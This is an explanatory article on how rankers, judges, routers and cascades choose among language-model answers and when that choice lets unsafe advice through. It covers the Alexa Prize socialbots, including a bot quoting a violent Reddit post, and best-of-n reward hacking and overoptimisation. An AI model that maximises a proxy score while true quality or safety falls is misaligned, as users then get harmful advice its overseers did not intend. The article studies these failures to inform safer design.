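# The safety of selectors in language systems: rankers, judges and routers that choose among answers or models

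## Where a language system chooses, and how a bad choice gets through

A selector is the component of a language system that chooses which of several answers or models to use for a user's request. These options are called candidates, and together they form the pool. Language models generate text partly at random, so one model gives different answers to the same question, and answers from different models vary even more. Developers can get better results from the same models by choosing well among them. Most selectors don't write any text themselves, but they determine what the user reads. A system can therefore give unsafe advice even when most of the answers it generated were harmless, because the selector may pick a harmful one.

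Suppose a person who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache. Generally it is not, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue system that would generate a set of candidate answers and estimate, for each one, the probability that human raters would find it safe. The system drops every candidate whose estimate falls below a threshold and ranks the rest by quality. The quality score is three times the estimated probability that the answer is sensible, plus the probability that it is specific, plus the probability that it is interesting. The user gets the answer with the highest score.

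The ranking formula has no term for safety, so it doesn't penalize an answer for barely passing the safety threshold. It favors confident, detailed answers whether or not their advice is sound. Thoppilan and colleagues introduced a separate safety measure because a dialogue model can score high on quality and still be unsafe for its users.

### Four points at which a system chooses

A router chooses a model before any answer exists. It reads the request and sends it to one model from the pool, and only that model answers. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes the usual aim as keeping easy requests on small, cheap models and saving the large ones for hard requests. A router can also aim for safety. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studies routers that predict how likely each model is to produce a harmful answer to the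 request, and pick the model with the lowest predicted risk.

A ranker chooses after generation, by scoring every finished answer and returning the top one, as LaMDA does. When all the answers come from one model, this is called best-of-n. The score can come from a reward model, which developers train on human or AI preferences to give an answer a number, or from a judge, which is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) treats both as functions that take a request and an answer and return a score. A reward model's scores are continuous, while a judge typically gives one of a few fixed grades.

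A cascade decides whether to use a stronger model after a small model has answered. The small model's answer comes with a confidence score, and if the score falls below a set threshold, the request passes to the stronger model. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, found that two-model cascades raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model for the same budget, and that adding more models gave almost no further gain. Because the cascade checks the first answer's score against a threshold and doesn't compare the answer with another, an unsafe answer reaches the user if the small model gave it with high confidence.

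How often that would happen depends on whether confidence drops when the answer is dangerous. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. Confidence averaged 94.9 out of 100 for correct answers and 87.8 for errors that could plausibly harm a patient. The study did not build a cascade on this score, but a threshold low enough to keep most of the correct answers would probably also keep many of the dangerous ones. Confidence worked better in grading school work, where low confidence did pick out the harder items. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found that small models from three families agreed with human graders much less on low-confidence items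 than on the rest.

An aggregator is a language model that reads several answers and writes a new one. *When to Ensemble* (2025) describes two well-known designs: LLM-Blender compares answers in pairs and fuses the best few into one, and mixture-of-agents passes the answers of several models to an aggregator over repeated rounds. Because an aggregator selects among claims and pieces of advice, its choices are harder to trace than a ranker's. It can copy a dangerous recommendation from one answer or leave out a warning from another.

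Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, sort methods for combining models by whether they combine them before, during or after text generation. Methods that blend models during generation raise different questions from those a selector raises. A selector chooses among whole answers or whole models, unlike the routers in mixture-of-experts networks, which pick parts of a single network for each token (a word or piece of a word).

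### The score and what it stands for

For a request x and candidates y₁ to yₙ, a ranker applies the rule

ŷ = argmax r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, n

where r is the score and ŷ is the answer the user gets. In words, the system returns the candidate with the highest score. A router that minimises predicted harm follows the same rule with models in place of answers and the sign of the score reversed.

The true criterion is what the system's owner wants from an answer. In the example, the advice should be safe for someone on warfarin and also of some use. No component can compute this directly, so the selector maximises a proxy score, a number that a machine can produce and that tends to be higher for better answers. A reward model's output is a proxy score. Developers train the model on pairs of answers to give a higher number to the one a rater preferred. The model therefore predicts what raters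 would like, and raters may like a fluent answer whose error they did not notice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 review of the statistics behind such training, warns that with a flawed reward model, taking the top-scoring answer can make matters worse.

A few subjects have checkers that come close to the true criterion, such as a proof assistant for a formal proof or an answer key for a sum. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that most subjects have no such checker, and that the checkers they do have score a proxy that a wrong answer can still pass. Checkers for the safety of free-form advice have the same limitation.

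*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how much a selector's results depend on how well its check matches correctness. In the experiment, a small model answered each of 512 school mathematics questions 32 times, and about 21% of the answers were right. A checker with access to the truth returned a correct answer for 77% of the questions, but for only 53% when the experimenters flipped 10% of its verdicts. Because most of the answers were wrong, that error rate let through about three wrong answers for every seven right ones. A checker that looked only at the format of the answers judged format accurately but returned a correct answer for 21% of the questions, no better than choosing at random.

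*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines a measure of this mismatch called selection error, which is how often a proxy score prefers the worse of two texts that differ in true worth, counting ties as half. In that study, a scorer that checked only the final decision, and not whether the explanation for it was faithful, had a selection error of 0.504, about the same as chance. A quality score without a safety term has much the same problem with safety. It picks the safer answer more often than chance only if safe answers also tend to score well on its other measures, and less often than chance if unsafe answers tend to be more specific and engaging.

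### Three conditions for an unsafe answer to reach the user

In a system that samples, filters and ranks, the user gets an unsafe answer only if all of the following hold:

- the pool contains an unsafe answer;
- that answer passes the safety filter, if there is one;
- it outscores every safe answer that also passed.

The warfarin question shows how each can work or fail. The numbers below are invented. They are based on LaMDA's quality formula, which has a maximum of 5, and assume a safety threshold of 0.80.

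| Answer | What it advises | Estimated safety | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Avoid ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk; ask a pharmacist about paracetamol | 0.96 | 3.7 |
| B | Ask a doctor | 0.98 | 2.9 |
| C | Be careful when combining medicines | 0.93 | 3.2 |
| D | Ibuprofen is fine; gives a dose and a timetable | 0.84 | 4.1 |

With the values in the table, all three conditions hold. D is in the pool, its estimated safety of 0.84 is above the threshold, and its score of 4.1 is higher than A's 3.7. The user therefore reads that ibuprofen is fine, even though the other three answers were safe.

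If the model had generated another cautious answer instead of D, the user would have received A. Which answers the model generates is partly a matter of chance, and drawing more of them makes it more likely that the pool contains an unsafe answer as well as a safe one. With D in the pool, a filter threshold of 0.90 would have removed it, and A would again have won. A threshold of 0.97, however, would have left only B, which is harmless but gives the user almost no information. A better ranker could also have prevented the failure without any change to the filter. If it had accounted for medical accuracy and scored D at 3.5, D would have passed the filter but lost to A.

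A filter can also err by rejecting safe answers. Suppose it reacts to any mention of bleeding or dangerous combinations, and rates A, B and C below 0.80. Only D then passes, so it wins whatever its score. If D failed too, the system would have nothing to return, so its owner needs to decide beforehand what happens in that case, such as returning a fixed refusal.

Nearly the same conditions apply to a router. A bad choice gets through when one of the models would answer the request unsafely, no rule keeps such requests away from that model, and the router gives it the best score. The router has to score the models from the request alone, since there is no answer yet to examine.

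### In what sense the selector is the weak point

Selection errors are usually separated from generation errors by comparing the selector with a perfect one, often called an oracle, which always takes a good candidate when the pool holds one. The oracle's success rate is the highest that any selector could achieve with that pool. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* measures the selector's loss as the difference between this maximum and the actual success rate. If D reaches the user while A, B and C are in the pool, the selector made the error. If all four answers had recommended ibuprofen, no selector could have avoided it. According to *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), more effort in judging reduces selection errors but cannot supply an answer that the model never generates.

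*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states that if every model in the pool is wrong on a share β of requests, no router, vote or cascade can be right more often than 1 − β. On a set of questions put to 15 models, the best single model was right 92.3% of the time and a perfect selector would have been right 96.7% of the time, but the routers Chen trained captured almost none of that difference. The same reasoning applies to safety. If every candidate is unsafe for some share of requests, a system that must return one of the candidates will give unsafe answers at least that often. A system can avoid this minimum if it may decline to answer, or if it is an aggregator, which can write something that was in none of the answers it read.

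In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) measured how often poor ranking was responsible when a system returned an unsafe answer. They took 714 test prompts from collections of harmful requests, drew 256 answers to each from a 7-billion-parameter model, filtered them with the safety classifier Llama Guard and ranked the remaining answers with a reward model called Beaver. Excluding requests for which no answer passed the filter, the system returned an unsafe answer 13.4% of the time. In 1.6% of cases, no safe answer had passed the filter. In 11.7%, at least one had, but an unsafe answer scored higher. A better ranking of the same answers would therefore have avoided about seven in eight of the failures. Some of the 1.6% may also have been avoidable, since the filter can discard safe answers. Another classifier assigned the labels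 "safe" and "unsafe", and it also makes mistakes.

### When selection makes a system safer

A selector whose score tracks safety can also make a system considerably safer than its average answer, and some early evidence supports this. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful replies from several of Anthropic's models. One version of the system drew 16 answers and kept those that a preference model rated least harmful. It was the hardest to provoke at all three model sizes, ahead even of models trained by reinforcement learning on the same preferences, although it often stayed harmless by being evasive. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports a similar result for DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow. Combining reinforcement learning with a ranking of eight answers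 did best both on raters' preferences and on resistance to attempts to make the agent break its rules.

In an experiment by Wachi and colleagues, drawing more answers per request raised or lowered the rate of unsafe answers, depending on which reward model ranked them. The rate was 9.1% with a single draw. With 256 draws, it rose to 13.4% when the Beaver reward model ranked the answers, but fell to 6.8% when Skywork ranked the same answers with the same filter and safety labels.

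Merging answers can also reduce harm. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested councils in which four models answered a case and ranked one another's anonymised answers before a chair model wrote the final one. A judge model found potential harm in 10.0% of answers from the council of leading commercial models, compared with an average of 22.5% for its individual members. The potential harm that remained in council answers more often came from omissions, such as a missing management step.

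The average member is an easy standard to beat, though. An owner who can test the models in advance could use the safest one for everything, so a selector is worth using for safety only if it is safer than that model. GPT-5.2 on its own gave harmful answers 7 percentage points less often than the council of faster models it belonged to. Wind and colleagues found a similar pattern in majority votes among three models on the radiology questions. The votes made fewer high-risk errors than the average of all 34 models, but on average did slightly worse than their own best member. When the models worked without reference material, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of the questions.

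## What the selector is rewarded for: the Alexa Prize socialbots

The main decision in building a selector is what its score should reward. The Alexa Prize, a competition Amazon launched in 2016, provides an early public record of that decision. University teams built socialbots, chatbots for casual conversation that people talked to through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Many bots produced several replies at each turn and used a ranker to pick one. The teams trained their rankers on different signals and published the results.

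### The competition

*Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) is Amazon's account of the competition's first year. When a user said "let's chat", Alexa connected them to one of the competing bots without naming the team behind it. The user could stop at any time, and Alexa then asked them to rate, from one to five stars, how they felt about speaking with that socialbot again. The long-term goal was a coherent, engaging 20-minute conversation. Fifteen bots went live in May 2017. User ratings alone decided two of the three finalists, so the teams had a strong reason to build bots that users would rate highly.

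Amazon also used the ratings to select among the bots. In the early months, it sent more users to the bots with higher average ratings. Every bot got an equal share of users only in the semifinals.

Most bots combined three sources of replies. Templates are sentences the team wrote in advance, with gaps for names or facts. Retrieval finds existing text, such as a news summary, an encyclopedia entry or a Reddit comment, for the bot to read out. Neural generators write new text. A team can check its templates before anyone hears them, but can't check everything a bot might retrieve or generate.

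### MILABOT: crowd labels and user ratings compared

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, the Alexa Prize entry from the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. It had 22 response models. Some filled in templates, and others retrieved text from Reddit, from reader comments on Washington Post articles or from Google search results. If a reply was marked as a priority, as the answer to "What is your name?" was, the system returned it at once. Otherwise a ranker chose among the candidate replies.

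The ranker was a small neural network that took 1,458 features of the conversation and the candidate reply as input. These included numerical representations of the words, the overlap between the reply and the user's last utterance, and which model had produced the reply. No feature measured whether a reply was offensive or harmful, although the word representations could carry some of that information.

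To train the network, the team paid crowd workers for 199,678 labels. Each worker saw a conversation with four candidate replies and graded how appropriate each one was, from 1 to 5. The network learned to predict the probability p of each grade, and the score was the expected grade:

score = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

With this formula, a reply equally likely to be excellent or very poor scores 3, the same as a reply certain to be acceptable. A builder who worries about rare but serious failures would want the selector to choose the second reply.

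The labels were also a limited measure of safety. The lowest grade covered both inappropriate replies and replies that made no sense, so the network couldn't learn to treat a harmful reply as worse than a confused one. The team replaced swear words with stars before showing the replies to workers, so workers did not grade exactly what a user would have heard. Workers also tended to overrate bland, general replies, and the team lowered those grades by hand. That probably made conversations livelier, but it also took points away from replies that are rarely harmful. On test data, about 46% of the replies this ranker chose had one of the two lowest grades.

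The team trained a second ranker on users' star ratings. Users rated whole conversations, so the team had to divide each rating among the replies. In a conversation with T turns and a rating of R, each reply received a reward of R/T, or zero if the user's next utterance was negative. For example, a reply in a 20-turn conversation rated 4 normally received 0.2. The team then used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, to make the ranker more likely to choose the kinds of replies that had received higher rewards.

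A third ranker learned from simulated conversations. The simulator predicted the type of utterance the user would make next, and the crowd-label network supplied the reward, from −2 for a very poor reply to +2 for an excellent one. This ranker could learn to plan ahead, but its reward included no real users' ratings.

Serban and colleagues compared the rankers in three live tests in July and August 2017, assigning users to a ranker at random. The table shows the average ratings.

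| How the system chose replies | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: a question-answering service first, then templates | 2.86 | – | – |
| Ranker trained on crowd labels | 2.80 | – | – |
| Two rankers trained with a model that predicted user ratings | 2.74 and 2.84 | – | – |
| Ranker trained directly on user ratings | 2.86 | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| Ranker trained in simulation, with crowd labels as reward | 3.15 | 2.92 | 3.06 |

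In the first test, with about 200 users for each version, the simulation-trained ranker did significantly better than the others, and its score of 3.15 was above the semifinal average of 2.92 for all teams. The fixed rule, which involved no learning, did about as well as every other ranker in that test. In the two later tests, the simulation-trained ranker did not differ significantly from the one trained directly on ratings. The tests therefore don't establish that either training signal is better, even for pleasing users.

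The paper suggests that a change in audience explains part of the shift. The first test fell in the summer holidays, and many users appeared to be children or teenagers. If so, a ranker trained on ratings reflects the tastes of whoever was using the system when the team collected those ratings.

The two leading rankers chose different kinds of replies. The one trained on ratings strongly favoured general template replies, which Serban and colleagues describe as among the safest in the system. The one trained in simulation more often chose newspaper comments and search results. Serban and colleagues call this strategy riskier, meaning that a bad choice could derail the conversation, but they did not measure harm. A team also has the least control over text from the web, so the second ranker may have exposed users to more harmful text. If so, training on ratings favoured caution in this case.

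The MILABOT team handled safety mainly through rules that were not part of the score. It edited some templates to avoid obscene language and wrote prepared replies for 315 trigger phrases, many of which dealt with the competition's ban on giving political or religious opinions. The paper describes no classifier that screened the remaining candidates for offensive content. The failures it reports are irrelevant replies, dull replies and speech-recognition errors. It gives no count of offensive replies, so how often the ranker chose one is unknown.

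### Alana: learning from whole conversations

*An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) describes Alana, a finalist from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. Alana first removed candidates that contained profanity. It then went through a priority list of bots, from a quiz game to a question-answering service called Evi, and returned the first reply it found. If the list produced no reply, Alana turned to a news bot, provided the conversation was already about one of that bot's stories. The ranker chose only when these steps produced no reply. If filtering left no candidates, Alana told a random fun fact.

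The team wrote its first ranker by hand, as a weighted sum. It rewarded replies that mentioned the same names as the user, asked a question or had a positive tone. It penalised repetition and similarity to a list of dull replies such as "I don't know". Nothing in the sum measured safety, and the penalty for dullness may have made the bot less safe, since "I don't know" is sometimes the safest reply.

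The second ranker was a linear classifier trained on user ratings. Every reply in a conversation rated 4 or 5 counted as a positive example, and every reply in a conversation rated 1 or 2 counted as a negative one. The team chose this signal because rankers that score each reply separately often pick safe but dull replies. They had first tried training on film dialogue, tweets and old chat logs, but the ranker learned only to favour replies that resembled those texts.

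When replies are labelled this way, an offensive reply in a conversation that the user otherwise enjoys enters training as a good example. The paper does not discuss this safety problem. For common kinds of reply, such errors even out over thousands of conversations. But seriously harmful replies are rare, so the training data may contain too few for the ranker to learn that they lower ratings.

The team trained this ranker on 60,000 examples, and it classified 69.4% of new examples correctly. In live use, its average rating was 3.28 over 272 conversations, compared with 3.26 over 191 for the handwritten ranker. This difference is far too small to show that training on user feedback can keep improving the system, though Papaioannou and colleagues take it as evidence of that. In MILABOT's first test, with similar numbers of users, the margin of error was about 0.2.

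Safety in Alana depended on the filter, on handwritten replies to subjects such as sex, and on the choice of training data. A generator trained on Twitter was often offensive, and the team left it out of the final system. The team also found that word lists miss much profanity because it depends on context, so in one experiment they used subtitles only from films rated suitable for all ages.

For the 2018 contest, Alana's developers added their own labels, marking replies by hand as appropriate, inappropriate or potentially appropriate, and trained the selection model on them, according to Amazon's report on that year, *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2018).

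### Viola: a trained ranker with rules and a filter

By the fourth contest, neural generators produced many of the candidate replies. *Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021) describes a bot from the University of Southern California whose ranker compared each candidate with the conversation so far. The team trained the ranker on about 60,000 candidate replies that annotators had marked as good or bad.

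The choice of bad examples made a large difference. On held-out conversations, picking at random gave a good reply 54.9% of the time, and the ranker gave one 58.2% of the time before this training. Training it with good replies from other conversations as the bad examples raised the figure only to 59.1%, while using replies that annotators had rejected in the same conversation raised it to 69.5%. A ranker that should avoid unsafe replies probably needs the same kind of training, on unsafe replies that its own system produces. After the team deployed the better version, the weekly average user rating rose from 3.361 to 3.395, but there was no control group.

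Viola dealt with safety in three places. The annotators judged whether a reply suited a friendly and unbiased socialbot, so the score partly reflected safety. A classifier called Detoxify removed candidates that it rated as too offensive. The team had replaced Amazon's offensive-speech classifier because it flagged harmless sentences, including one about kicking someone's butt in Mario Kart. Following the competition's rules, Viola used templates to respond to signs of distress and to requests for medical, financial or legal advice.

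The annotators treated every factual statement as true, because the ranker had no means of checking facts. Cho and colleagues left factual accuracy to the generators and to possible further safeguards. In a case like the warfarin question, a friendly reply that says ibuprofen is fine would probably count as good, and a classifier for insults and obscenity would not flag it. The user's protection would then depend on the rule for medical questions, which works only if the system recognises the question as medical. Cho and colleagues report that details as small as punctuation could change how their system classified a user's request.

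The team reports failures that include repetition, invented human experiences and poor handling of short or garbled speech. Many users talked to the bot only to make it say something problematic, and the training data contained few good examples of how to respond to them. Like the other two teams, Cho and colleagues don't report how often an unsafe reply reached a user.

### What Amazon reported about offensive speech

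In 2017, Amazon monitored the bots' replies with a list of banned words. When a bot said something offensive, Amazon switched it off, told its team and kept it offline for at least six hours. This limited repeat offences, but the first user had already heard the reply. Ram and colleagues say such incidents remained infrequent but give no rate.

Amazon also tested classifiers that could screen replies in advance. They did best on profanity, catching 90% of cases with accuracy above 97%. For racially offensive replies, accuracy was 96% and the classifier caught 70%. For insults, accuracy was 93%, but the classifier caught only 40%. A classifier can miss most insults and still have high accuracy because most replies contain none. Ram and colleagues list violent replies, including encouragement to commit violence, as a separate category but give no result for them.

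A year later, Amazon offered the teams a better classifier. Khatri and colleagues used a list of about 800 offensive words to sort internet forums, and an early classifier to pick out sensitive and harmless comments. They then trained the final model on 10 million comments of each kind. On 6,000 utterances from the competition, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the word list. It also flagged a sentence calling Santa Claus an elaborate lie, which contains no offensive word but could upset a child. Khatri and colleagues explain that adding words to the list doesn't solve the problem, because listing words such as "ugly" and "devil" causes false alarms, while leaving them out lets offensive sentences through.

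Amazon's published measures of quality don't show whether the bots became safer. The main one, the response error rate, counts incorrect, irrelevant and inappropriate replies together. It ranged from 20.8% to 28.6% in the 2017 semifinals. Gabriel, Liu and colleagues report an average of 9.5% for the finalists in the 2020 semifinals in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa*. The bots clearly made fewer errors overall, but the number of harmful replies could have followed a different trend.

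### How harmful text from the web reached users

In December 2018, Reuters reported that a socialbot had told a customer in 2017 to kill their foster parents (Dastin, 2018, *'Kill your foster parents': Amazon's Alexa talks murder, sex in AI experiment*). The customer complained in a review on Amazon's website. According to people familiar with the matter, an investigation found that the bot had quoted a Reddit post without its context.

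These sources show where the text came from and that a user heard it, but not how the system chose it. Dastin doesn't name the bot or say whether it had a ranker. Judging from how the published systems worked, a retrieval model most likely found the post because it resembled the conversation. The post contains no swear word, so a profanity list would have let it through. A ranker or a priority rule then probably chose it over any other candidates. If the user had mentioned foster parents, a ranker like Alana's or MILABOT's could have favoured the post, since both took account of words that the reply shared with the user's utterance.

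Vice's *Amazon's Alexa Told Someone to Kill Your Foster Parents* quotes Amazon as saying that a socialbot may "accidentally ingest" or learn inappropriate material from the internet. That describes a problem with training data, but the investigation suggested that the bot had quoted a post. A builder needs to know which happened, because cleaning the training data does not stop a bot from reading out a post it looks up during the conversation.

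In a second case, the leader of Heriot-Watt's team told Reuters that its bot had recited the Wikipedia entry for masturbation to a customer, although the team had added safeguards to keep it away from risky subjects. In the 2017 version of Alana, factual answers from Evi had priority over the ranker. If the entry came from Evi, the ranker never compared it with another reply, and an encyclopedia's neutral wording would have passed a profanity filter.

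Dastin describes another bot that talked about sex using words such as "deeper", which are harmless by themselves. In response to such cases, Amazon gave the teams filtering tools, scanned transcripts, and shut down offending bots until the teams fixed them. The company called the incidents "quite rare". The known cases are few relative to the 1.7 million conversations that the three 2018 finalists held between August and November alone, but neither Amazon nor Reuters gives a total number of incidents.

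### Choosing the signal

A builder can train or tune a selector on user ratings, on conversation length, on labels for individual replies or on a written standard. The table lists the advantages of each signal and the unsafe answers it is likely to favour. The last column is inferred from how the signals work, because none of the three teams compared how many unsafe replies each signal led to.

| Signal | What speaks for it | Unsafe answers it may favour |
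|---|---|---|
| User rating | Comes from the people the system serves and covers the whole conversation | Pleasant but wrong advice; agreement with a harmful plan |
| Conversation length | Available for every conversation, even without a rating | Provocation; replies that keep someone talking who needs help elsewhere |
| Label on each reply | Judges single replies, including ones that no user heard | Fluent errors that the labeller misses or has instructions to ignore |
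| Written standard | States in advance what is unacceptable, so the builder can test for it | Harm that the authors did not foresee or that the system fails to recognise |

User ratings are much more informative about whole bots than about single conversations. Ram and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the users' ranking of the bots and a ranking by Amazon employees acting as judges. Amazon's model for predicting a user's rating of a conversation, trained on 60,000 conversations, reached a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the real ratings, and MILABOT's reached 0.19. Ratings give the least information about single replies, which are what a ranker has to choose between. Routers that learn from users' preferences between models face a related difficulty.

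Ratings also leave out many users whose reactions matter most for safety. Serban and colleagues could use only rated conversations, and they expected that users who left without giving a rating were often dissatisfied. Someone who hears a disturbing reply and says "stop" may therefore never appear in the training data.

Conversation length can be measured even when users don't give a rating. Gabriel and colleagues report that bots whose longest conversations were longer also tended to have higher average ratings. But length is easy to increase without improving the conversation. Khatri and colleagues describe two periods in 2017 when teams added games and quizzes to lengthen conversations and raise ratings, until Amazon told them to remove the games. In MILABOT's first test, the ranker with the longest conversations was rated only 2.86. Its conversations averaged 37.5 utterances, including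 both the user's and the bot's, while the winner's averaged 30.3. MILABOT's developers suspected that some of the extra length came from frustrated users repeating themselves.

Labels on single replies avoid the problem of dividing credit, and they let a team show raters the unsafe candidates directly. Their quality depends on the question the raters answer. MILABOT's raters gave the same grade to nonsense and to inappropriate replies, and Viola's raters ignored factual errors. Crowd workers or annotators working for the team labelled the replies in these projects. For medical or legal advice, a builder would need raters who can recognise a dangerous mistake.

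The competition had written rules, such as bans on political opinions and medical advice, but MILABOT and Viola applied them through templates that ran when the system recognised a certain kind of request. Those templates don't stop a violent Reddit post from appearing in an ordinary conversation. A standard for the replies themselves, such as "never encourage violence", would have covered the foster-parents case if raters had applied it to candidate replies and the team had trained a filter or ranker on their judgments. The system could then use user ratings to choose among the replies that meet the standard, which would limit the damage when users like something that is bad for them.

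## Sampling many answers and keeping the best-scored one

A builder who has a score must still choose how many answers to draw for each request and how strictly to follow the score when picking one. Both choices affect safety because they change how much the score influences what users read, and drawing more answers increases that influence. This helps if safe answers tend to score well, but does harm if some kind of unsafe answer tends to score well.

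### The procedure, and how far it moves a model's output

Best-of-n has three steps:

1. Draw n answers to the request independently from one model, the base model.
2. Compute the score of each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

Selection changes how often users see each answer, but the model could have given any of those answers without it. Researchers usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they divide each answer's probability with selection by its probability without, take the logarithm, and average the results over the answers that users receive. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if selection has no effect, and at one nat the answers users receive are typically 2.7 times as likely as they were without selection.

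For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Upper limit in nats | Typical rise in an answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.9 times |
| 16 | 1.84 | 6.3 times |
| 64 | 3.17 | 24 times |
| 256 | 4.55 | 95 times |

The formula follows from ranking all the answers the model could give by their score. Let u be an answer's position in this ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws tends to land near 1, with probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the positions of the best draws gives log n − (n − 1)/n.

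*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula gives an upper limit on the divergence, not the exact value that earlier work had assumed. The formula treats every draw as a different answer with its own score, but a model that always gives the same short refusal has a divergence of zero, however many answers the system draws.

The divergence is a poor measure of danger. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a selector can move far from the base model in a direction where the score is accurate, or move only a little in a direction where it is wrong. A simpler limit is more useful for safety. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, because the answer has only n chances to appear. With n = 16, a type of harmful answer that the model gives once in 100,000 draws therefore reaches users at most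 16 times in 100,000.

### How often a rare answer wins

Suppose that a share p of the base model's answers have a dangerous trait, such as telling someone on warfarin to take ibuprofen, and that these answers outscore all others. The user then gets a dangerous answer whenever at least one of the n draws has the trait. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the share of users who get a dangerous answer is

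1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to a trait found in 1% of the base model's answers, and adds three other ways a score could treat the trait.

| Scores of answers with the trait | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than all others | 1% | 3.9% | 15% | 63% |
| Spread evenly over the top tenth of all answers | 1% | 3.4% | 8.1% | 10% |
| Unrelated to the trait | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
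| Lower than all others | 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If the score is unrelated to the trait, the rate stays at 1%, because answers with the trait win in proportion to how often they are drawn. In the second row, the rate levels off at 10%, because nearly every winner at n = 100 comes from the top-scoring tenth of answers, where one in ten has the trait. With large n, the rate depends on how common the trait is among the highest-scoring answers. The average score of unsafe answers can therefore mislead a builder, because it may be low even when a few of them score higher than any other answer.

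Testing the base model by itself can miss the problem. If 1% of answers have a dangerous trait, a tester who reads 100 single answers has a 37% chance of never seeing it. If the builder then deploys the model with n = 100 and a score that ranks answers with the trait highest, 63% of users get a dangerous answer. The selector's amplification is the rate with selection divided by the rate without it, and builders can also estimate it from a live system's logs.

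Real scores usually fall between these extremes, which is why one of the two reward models that Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto tested raised the rate of unsafe answers and the other lowered it. Their system also had a safety filter, and they use the term "safety hacking" for an increase in unsafe answers with such a filter in place.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Every score contains some error, so some answers score higher than they deserve and others lower. The top-scoring answer is more likely to be one whose score is too high, so on average its score overstates its quality, even if the scorer is unbiased over all answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

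Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case in which the score is the true quality plus independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution. The share of the winner's lead over the average answer that reflects real quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If true quality and scoring error have equal variances, half of the winner's lead is error. With both variances set to 1, the best-scored of 16 answers has an average score of about 2.5 and an average true quality of 1.25. With 100 answers, those averages rise to about 3.5 and 1.8. The overstatement grows with the number of answers, so a builder shouldn't treat the winner's score as an estimate of how good or safe the answer is. A second scorer whose errors are unrelated to the first's would give a fairer estimate.

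In this simple case, true quality still rises with n, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that random error of this kind cannot explain a fall in quality. For quality to fall, the errors must be worst among the highest-scoring answers. Wahi notes that an error that is the same for every answer does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

Khalaf and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter model to generate 60,000 answers to a single summarisation request. They set the proxy score equal to the true score for most answers, but made a higher proxy score mean a worse answer among the highest-scoring ones. As n rose, the average true score went up and then down. Even when the flaw was limited to the top 5% of answers, another selection rule beat best-of-n by about 10% from n = 50 onward. With 50 draws, 92% of selected answers come from that top 5%, so the flaw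 affects almost every answer users receive, even though it rarely affects a single draw.

When true quality falls while the proxy score keeps rising, researchers call it reward hacking or overoptimisation. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The proxy score rises in all four cases, so a builder can't use it to tell which one applies.

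### The curve of 2022 and an update from 2026

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were the first to measure overoptimisation carefully. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90% of the comparisons. For each proxy, they took the answer it scored highest out of n and checked that answer's gold score.

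They fitted the following curve for best-of-n:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the improvement in the gold score over the base model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. α sets how fast R rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose this form using results up to n = 1,000 and tested it at n up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

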